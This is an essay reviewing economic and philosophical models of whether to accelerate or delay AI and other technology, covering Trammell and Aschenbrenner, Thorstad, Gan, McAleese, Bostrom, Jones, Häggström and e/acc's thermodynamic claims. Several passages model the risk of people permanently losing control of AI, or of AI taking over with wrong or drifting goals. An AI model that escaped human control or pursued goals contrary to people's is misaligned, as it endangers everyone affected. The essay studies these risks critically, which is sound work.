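Nothing so far gives a reason to think that the danger will eventually fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, accelerating it could be reckless. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity was passing through a "time of perils", in which it had gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to share his hope. "Safety is a luxury," they write, and richer societies buy more of it.

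Economists have suggested a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve. Countries pollute more as they industrialise, but once people are rich enough, they value clean air more than extra income. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be part of such a shift towards safety.

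In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society could consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but it consumes only a share x. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

The constant δ̄ (delta-bar) sets the overall scale of the danger. The exponent α (alpha) measures how steeply the danger rises with technology, and β (beta) how steeply it falls when people give up consumption. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption the same would be consuming half the share it did before, so its hazard rate would halve. The hazard rate falls in this way only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, people could never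 become safe without reducing their consumption to nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

Whether people will choose safety depends on another number, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, and to about 35% if γ is 1.5. An ideal planner keeps giving up consumption until the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the expected harm from the added danger. If C is consumption (A times x) and v is the value she places on civilisation's future, this means that

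C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v.

If γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how good life can become, so v approaches a ceiling. The left side keeps shrinking as people get richer, so the hazard rate must shrink too. Once v has levelled off, a γ of 1.5 means the planner halves the hazard rate each time consumption quadruples.

In this model, civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, the rate settles at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1, and use 1.5 in their main example.

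That example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is set at about 0.1% a year today. It peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century and then declines, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Some of the values were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so this isn't a forecast. Technology grows by 2% a year throughout. The planner also discounts future welfare at 2% a year, so the result doesn't require her to care much about the distant future.

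A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, a real but modest gain. If a ten-year delay would lower that chance by about as much, and ten years of research would reduce the risk from AI by more than one percentage point, the delay would be the better choice even for someone who accepted the rest of the model.

The safe future in this example also differs greatly from the one Andreessen promises. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%, because society gives up an ever larger share of what it could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they aren't arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should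 never give up much for safety, and write that if that view is right, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper".

In *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, Pethokoukis draws a stronger conclusion from the 2024 version, arguing that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But the result concerns a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the danger speeds up together. It doesn't show that AI should advance faster while everything else continues at its current pace.

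The policy response may also help with transition risk. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the main example. However, the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses fits this assumption because it costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory has to buy its own.

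### Who would make the sacrifice?

Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. In *High risk, low reward*, he first shows how much the value of reducing extinction risk depends on whether it does. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life, and reducing this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk instead stays at 20% for only two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, the same reduction is worth about 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the reduction is worth only about three, because humanity will probably die out before the risk falls.

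People who think that the risk is high and that preventing extinction matters enormously must therefore assume that the danger will end soon. Thorstad objects that they have little evidence for this. They think today's technology is dangerous because it is so powerful, but future technology will be even more powerful.

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best available, but he criticises an early version of it, which divided the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector and assumed that danger grew with the quantity of consumer goods. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers people fear, such as rogue AI and engineered plagues, come from knowledge rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model avoids this criticism, and it does make the hazard rate depend directly on technology.

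Two of Thorstad's other objections still apply. The first is that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Full protection from asteroids would require technology to deflect them, which could also push one towards Earth. Spending more on safety might then not reduce the hazard rate in the way β represents. Thorstad also doubts that governments will spend close to the best amount, because safety benefits the whole world and each country would rather others paid for it.

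Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, objected that treating policy as a single decision by all of humanity means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A united humanity would spend nothing on nuclear weapons to use against itself, and after SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19 early. Real governments do otherwise because they fear each other and each bears only part of the harm from a global disaster.

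The planner's equation gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each of which cares only about its own citizens. Each gets the full benefit of its own risky production but suffers only a twentieth of the expected harm. If consumption and the value placed on the future are the same as in the planner's case, the countries will together tolerate a hazard rate twenty times the planner's. Growth might still lower that rate eventually, since people value safety more as they get richer. But even a tenfold increase in cumulative risk would reduce the 65% chance of survival to just over 1%.

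Rivalry is a more serious problem than selfishness, because wealth may not reduce it. A government that fears conquest will keep building dangerous weapons however rich its citizens are, and growth gives it more money to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures could weaken or reverse their result, but say the failures would have to be severe and lasting. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures have been both, at least where countries compete for military power.

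### When safety can't keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of how acceleration could make catastrophe certain. Suppose that the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a second factor, q, which stands for the weakness of society's safeguards. The safeguards improve with time however fast technology advances, so that q = (1 + t)^−2, where t is time. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster progress. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and as long as k is less than 1, adding it up over all future time gives

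X = 1/(1 − k).

When k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. When k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

Some safeguards seem to take time to develop however fast AI advances. Governments take years to negotiate treaties, and engineers often learn how a system fails only by watching it in use. If most safeguards against AI are like this, speeding up AI leaves people less protected at each level of capability. But if faster progress speeds up the safeguards equally, the time argument applies again.

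In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies this accounting to an AI scenario that draws on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to surpassing the best human experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan attributes half the danger to having such systems in use and half to the steps between them.

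If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches the same development to 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. But if the research is as productive as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance from 75% to 15%, as long as developers spend the pause on safety. Gan chose that productivity to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements and points out that nobody has measured it. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but the comparison shows that the two sides need to find out how productive safety research is.

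An early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this scenario, even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers later move faster through the most dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because it leaves people waiting with a much more dangerous system. The benefit of the early pause could disappear if the rush afterwards made each step riskier.

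### Could AI protect people from everything else?

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might detect new diseases, prevent wars and deflect asteroids. Every year without it would then expose people to dangers it could have removed.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares the benefit of delaying superintelligence with the risk of facing asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats for longer without it. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the existential risk from the other threats at about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove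 about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even if McAleese overestimates the value of the research tenfold, the other threats don't justify hurrying.

Other new technologies are a better reason to think faster progress could make extinction less likely. Ord's estimates of the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other future man-made dangers add up to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese considers the argument that superintelligence should therefore come before the other dangerous technologies. People would face the risk from AI in either order, but if superintelligence came first and they survived it, they would have its help with the rest.

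But waiting also gives people time to make AI safer. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 30% risk of extinction, and waiting means first facing an 8% risk from biotechnology. Waiting is still safer if it lowers the risk from AI below about 24%.

The case for hurrying AI also depends on when the other dangers arrive. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century adds about 0.08 percentage points a year, and McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove roughly twelve times that much. Hurrying makes more sense if a particularly dangerous technology is about to arrive, or if alignment research has stopped making progress. He also notes that people could change the order in which the technologies arrive by delaying the other dangerous ones rather than rushing AI.

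The argument also assumes that AI reduces the other dangers more than it increases them. According to *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner himself worries that superintelligence could give many people cheap access to new weapons of mass destruction, though he thinks alignment is solvable. If it did, building AI first wouldn't spare people the other dangers, because AI would create some of them.

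## How much risk could the benefits to living people justify?

An accelerationist can concede that haste makes extinction more likely and still think the risk worth taking, because everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers what would be best for people who already exist. His earlier "Astronomical Waste" argued that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed for the sake of people who might one day exist.

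Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. Without a bypass, a patient with severe coronary disease may have only months to live, though his risk of dying on any particular day is small. His risk is much higher on the day of the operation, but if he survives, he gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

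He takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds matter morally.

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying in a world without superintelligence, and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. If that chance stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by it, so a chance of 2.5% a year means 40 more years. Let q0 and q1 stand for how good a year of life is before and after the launch, and x for the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Without superintelligence, a person can expect 40 years of quality q0, or q0/m0 in general. Launching is better if

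(1 − x) · q1/m1 > q0/m0,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the years are equally good, the threshold for the risk of killing everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Launching at any lower risk would raise life expectancy.

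If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years of life to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if each year were also twice as good. The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that ageing would end. It also depends on the alternative being never to build superintelligence, a position that hardly anyone who wants to slow AI down has to defend.

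### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose people can delay the launch, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is now 50%, waiting a year lowers it to 45%, so the chance of a successful launch rises from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%. About 2.5% of people die during that year, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. But if the risk is only 10%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of about 1.1%. Since 2.5% of people still die, it would be better to launch.

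In Bostrom's model, people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If research removes a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a tenth a year makes r about 0.105.) With his figures for mortality, that means launching when the risk reaches about 19%. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

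| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

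People with 1,400 years to gain are hardly more patient than people with 40 years to lose. In the earlier calculation, with a 40-year horizon and a 90% chance of success, one more percentage point of safety justified a delay of about five months. In Bostrom's model, it justifies about five and a half months. The potential gain is 35 times as large, but anyone who dies during the delay misses all of it.

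Discounting changes the answer more. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of it a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. But discounting can also favor launching sooner if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life to start soon.

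So far, the calculations have treated a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore raises the number of years to a power below one, using 0.74 as his main case, based on research in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, and the now-or-never threshold without discounting falls from 97% to about 93%. Somebody with these preferences would turn down the coin flip but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems much bolder than most people are.

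Even with these adjustments, the best policy can still involve a large risk. Bostrom considers a case with the 3% discount rate, this degree of risk aversion, and life that is twice as good after the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best policy is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

An average also hides large disagreements between people. If research again removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula above implies that someone with five years left to live should want to launch as soon as the risk is below about 65%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is about 13%. Bostrom adds that the poor and the miserable have less to lose than the comfortable, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. A person who thinks that seventy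 years are enough for anyone would favour a later one. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it.

### Hurry first, pause later

The first models treat safety research as equally productive at every stage. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. He expects that after a year or so they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow again. So he suggests a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely.

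In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. Research then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the following year, before slowing down. The table applies those rates to a starting risk of 50%.

| Plan | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in five years, no pause | 5 years | 39% |
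| AGI in five years, then a pause | 6.3 years | 20% |
| AGI immediately, then a pause | 1.3 years | 26% |
| AGI immediately, no pause | none | 50% |

If developers could choose freely, the third plan would be the best option under Bostrom's model. It is earlier and safer than continuing as normal without a pause. It carries about six percentage points more risk than the second plan but saves five years.

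The last row shows that developers who hurry because they expect to pause later, and then find that they can't, launch at a higher risk than if they had never hurried. Bostrom notes that any lead among today's developers is only months long, which leaves the front-runner little time to pause on its own. He also chose the rates of progress for illustration. If researchers learned little from working with the finished system, hurrying to build it for the sake of those gains would be a mistake.

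A pause also gives people time for tests. Suppose that a new system is equally likely to carry a 10% or an 80% risk of catastrophe, and that it fails a safety test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk before the test is 45%. It falls to about 23% if the system passes and rises to 72% if it fails. Bostrom's own version has seven possible levels of risk and repeated tests, and the best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and hold back after failures. Tests would be useless to someone committed to unconditional acceleration because, as Bostrom stresses, they are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

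Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. AI development may move to less careful countries or into military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A government might build an oppressive system to enforce a ban, or a brief ban might become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its own lead to take precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. All this is plausible, but he doesn't quantify these dangers or include them in his calculations.

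It is also uncertain whether medicine could make progress against ageing without superintelligence. If it could, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom suggests that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence fifty years from now. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although one would greatly change his results. Bostrom replied that longevity research would be a good way to reduce the harm from waiting, but that it has made slow progress so far.

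### What is unlimited wealth worth?

Longer life is only part of what accelerationists promise. Andreessen also wants material abundance, and the Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much risk abundance could justify. In his main model, AI raises the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. A planner who wants the greatest expected welfare should use it if that risk is below

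1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is total welfare over time. The rule has the same form as Bostrom's, with welfare in place of years of life.

The acceptable risk depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the planner would accept a risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, she would accept only 4.9%.

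The difference arises because welfare has an upper limit only if γ is greater than 1. Call the average American's consumption today 1. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. An average American's year is therefore worth 6 today. It would be worth 6.5 if she were twice as rich, 6.9 if she were ten times as rich, and 7 if her wealth were infinite. Unlimited riches would improve her life by only a sixth, while extinction would cost her all of it. (Jones bases the 6 on standard estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes.)

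Adding up welfare over time, with the future discounted, gives 325 units without AI and 342 if AI brings 10% growth. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Even if AI brought infinite consumption on the first day, the total would rise only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

If AI also halves the death rate in Jones's model, from 1% to 0.5% a year, total welfare with a γ of 2 rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. Extra consumption adds less to a person's welfare as she gets richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

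| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds log utility unappealing here, because with a γ of exactly 1 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Most of the economics he draws on uses higher values of γ. If he is right to prefer higher values, Andreessen's argument about dying patients is much stronger than his promise of abundance, at least in countries that are already rich. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American, a year of life is worth 5 on the same scale, so unlimited wealth would improve her life by two fifths. Jones accepts that poorer people could reasonably take larger gambles.

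His planner also counts people who will be born later. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as she gives more weight to the future, but it can rise above 90% if AI does lengthen them, because later generations live longer too. In a simpler case, where the same number of people are born each year and AI permanently doubles lifespans, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

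That conclusion holds only if nobody would ever double the length of life without AI. Suppose that humanity has a million years ahead of it, and that ordinary medicine would double the length of life after 200 years. Refusing the gamble then loses half the welfare of those 200 years, which is equivalent to 100 years out of the million, so the acceptable risk is 0.01%. For anyone who values the distant future, the acceptable risk is therefore far lower if AI would only bring a benefit sooner than if it would make the benefit possible.

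Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small danger from AI, and might prefer not to build the most advanced systems if the danger couldn't be eliminated. That preference disappears only if welfare from consumption can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Their formula for welfare has no separate term for longer individual lives, which may explain much of the difference between their conclusion and Bostrom's.

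They also question the idea of a single dangerous moment. AI that takes over from human decision-makers could have the wrong goals from the start, or it could begin with good ones and fail to correct them as circumstances change. Let p1 be the probability that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it then takes over, p3 that its goals are wrong, and p4 that initially good goals later go wrong. The probability of disaster is

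p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4.

If each is one half, the total is about 19%, and a third of that comes from AI that seemed safe at first.

Bostrom's threshold is also lower if the danger continues after launch. If a successful launch still left a 1% chance each year that AI would kill everyone, people could expect to live another 93 years instead of 1,400, and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 57%.

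### Who is missing from the calculation?

Bostrom's paper upset some people who had learned from him to worry about extinction. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. His first objection, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Other readers complained that this choice settles the matter in advance. If only people now alive count, and only AI can save them from old age, it is no surprise that they should risk almost everything on AI.

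Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out what follows from one part at a time, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the result isn't an overall verdict on AI.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the policy. Suppose that the risk of human extinction starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. On Bostrom's first timing model, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. They could then expect to live another 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16% and still leave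 them a life expectancy of almost 700 years.

Living people also care about things other than their own lifespan. Bostrom considers love for children and grandchildren, which is a reason to wait, and love for parents and grandparents, which is a reason to hurry. He thinks the two may roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. People may also want their families to continue after them, or not want the world to end, and a count of healthy years leaves out both wishes.

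It is hard to say how strong such wishes are. One reader who shares Bostrom's sympathy for the person-affecting view argued that falling birth rates and weak climate policies show how little people care about posterity. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave the future ones with the debt. A critic answered that caring less about future people differs greatly from not minding if there are none. The critic seems right, and the calculation above suggests that caring even a little is enough to matter.

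Other readers thought that Bostrom had left out the worst outcomes. His model gives catastrophe a value of zero, which treats a quick death as the worst AI could do. But a tyrant who controlled AI might keep people alive in misery. If people thought the catastrophe would be as bad as 1,400 years of life would be good, the now-or-never threshold would be about 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of building such AI would be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

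### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery. If a company launches superintelligence, a few people decide for eight billion others, many of whom would refuse. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but if he is right, a planner who launches on their behalf is overruling them for their own good. He thinks it would take the consent of a solid majority of the world's population to justify such a step. (He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban.)

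Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In the exchanges that followed, he said that the outcome will probably depend on processes that are neither ideal nor especially legitimate, so the practical question is how people can make small improvements. That may be a realistic prediction, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to being put at risk without their consent.

A better reply is that delay also affects people without their consent. A supporter of acceleration compared a government that blocks medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. His opponent thought that failing to speed up a cure was different from doing harm, since nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before she would have made a discovery. Whoever is right about blame, a patient who dies during a pause has lost as much as one who dies in a catastrophe. But a society can end a pause if it changes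 its mind, which is impossible after extinction.

Another reader asked Bostrom to imagine killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the now-or-never model, this is no worse than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because each person has the same chance of survival. Most people would find the plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should probably think the gamble on everyone's lives is even worse, since the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild. Bostrom answered that the model leaves out much, including how benefits and losses are shared. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop. The example still shows that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to make a policy acceptable.

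### From a threshold to a policy

Bostrom denies that he called a 97% risk acceptable. The figure means only that life expectancy would rise on certain assumptions, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to answer for it. Bostrom conceded to another reader that people may well quote the paper too loosely, as they have much of his other work.

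The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the person-affecting view, but it also concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", which a hurried reader could easily take as advice.

Even read as advice, Bostrom's model would not support unconditional acceleration. If safety research achieves nothing and people discount the future at 3% a year, the model favours launching at a risk of 20% and never launching at 50%. A simpler model by Jones is even more sensitive. In it, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a risk of extinction each year people use it. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

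If that risk is 1%, the limit is 10. A year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption, and with log utility it doesn't reach 10 until people are 55 times as rich. The planner therefore runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5, which is below the current value of 6, so she switches the AI off immediately. An accelerationist who relies on this model therefore needs to know whether the risk is closer to 1% or 2%.

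## Can growth or intelligence be valued for its own sake?

Unconditional acceleration defeats itself only if people want speed for the sake of something a catastrophe would destroy, such as cures or abundance. An accelerationist could answer that growth or intelligence is good in itself, whoever has it, and that human welfare is not the goal. Jezos and bayeslord come close to this view in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* and try to base it on physics in a five-step argument.

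1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder.
3. Life is one result, since organisms that copy themselves use up free energy faster. Intelligence is another, since it helps living things find resources.
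4. Companies and states behave like larger organisms. Under capitalism they compete for resources, which go to those most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. People should help the whole process to speed up, and so follow the "will of the universe".

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) considers whether to halt the growth of computing because of the strain on the biosphere, and rejects the idea on the grounds that growth and complexity are "physical imperatives of the universe". With that phrase, the paper moves from description to advice. An "imperative" can mean either a law that matter is unable to break or a command that people ought to obey. Physics might establish that growth is an imperative in the first sense, but the accelerationist needs to show that people ought to pursue it.

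### What England's theory predicts

England became widely known for suggesting that the origin of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", as Scientific American reported. His work builds on Gavin Crooks's result about how likely a process is to run backwards. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. The atoms of the cloth could in principle all push together and send the ball back, but nobody will ever see this. Crooks showed that a process giving off heat Q at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reversal, where k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely.

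This explains the word "exponentially" in the e/acc notes. But Crooks compared a process with its own reversal, whereas Jezos and bayeslord need to compare different futures. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that a path that absorbs energy may be far more likely than its reverse without being more likely than some other path from the same starting point.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, do compare different outcomes. Suppose that an outside source of energy is acting on some matter, which could end up in arrangement A or arrangement B. Then, approximately,

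ln(p(A)/p(B)) = D + R + H − F,

where each letter on the right is the figure for A minus the figure for B. D measures internal disorder, because an arrangement that can come about in more ways is likelier. R measures how easily the change could run backwards. (This sounds odd, but a low barrier makes a journey easier in both directions.) H is the average heat given off along the way, in units of kT, and F is a penalty for heat that varies a lot from one run to the next.

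If A and B differ only in that A gives off ten more units of heat, A is about 22,000 times as likely as B. But suppose A is also more orderly, so D is −8, and its heat is less reliable, so F is 4. The right-hand side is then −8 + 10 − 4 = −2, and A is only about a seventh as likely as B. Jezos and bayeslord in effect keep H and drop the other three terms. Perunov and colleagues themselves warn against this, noting that the outcome with the greatest average heat needn't be likely.

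England explains the mechanism with a ball in a mountain range, where each position stands for an arrangement of matter. Without outside energy, the ball mostly rolls downhill. An energy source adds ski lifts that work only from certain positions. If a lift carries the ball over a ridge and the far side has no lift, the ball stays there, so the arrangements that last often show signs of having absorbed energy in the past. In one of his simulations, masses and springs that could hook and unhook were shaken at a fixed frequency, and they settled into arrangements that absorbed unusually large amounts of energy at that frequency.

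In other simulations, the matter absorbed a lot of energy at first and then settled into arrangements that absorbed less. In *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked England which rule requires matter to absorb energy as fast as possible. England replied that "there is no such rule". He had already written in 2015, in a passage quoted by a reader of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards" instead of a vibrating goblet. His theory is consistent with a civilisation wrecking itself by absorbing too much energy too quickly.

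Later research hasn't supplied the missing rule. Calvert and Randall (2023), in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, observe that matter in thermal equilibrium favours low-energy arrangements, but that no comparable property determines which arrangements it favours once an outside source is driving it. They find that "rattling", roughly how readily a system leaves an arrangement, predicts which arrangements many driven systems will spend their time in, but rattling doesn't measure intelligence. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reviews counterexamples to the older idea that driven systems settle wherever they produce the most, or the least, entropy.

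The evidence from biology is mixed. Pross and Pascal (2017) note in *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic of biological evolution* that cells breaking down glucose produce only slightly more entropy than the minimum physics requires. They also simulated a chemical that copies itself by consuming a resource, then added a second chemical that preys on the first. The system became more complex and never returned to its earlier state, but on their figures the first chemical used up the resource half as fast, so evolution had increased complexity while reducing dissipation.

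On the other side, *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane* finds that more efficient enzymes dissipate more energy, though its main examples are two enzyme families and it leaves open whether the pattern holds across life. Michaelian (2026), in *Molecular Dissipative Structuring*, calls dissipation the fundamental creative force in biology. The link between life and dissipation is therefore a serious scientific hypothesis, but it falls far short of establishing a law about civilisations.

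England's equations are even further from being a law about the universe. They apply to matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from outside, as the Earth does from the sun. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the universe as a whole doesn't meet these conditions, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside to supply it with energy.

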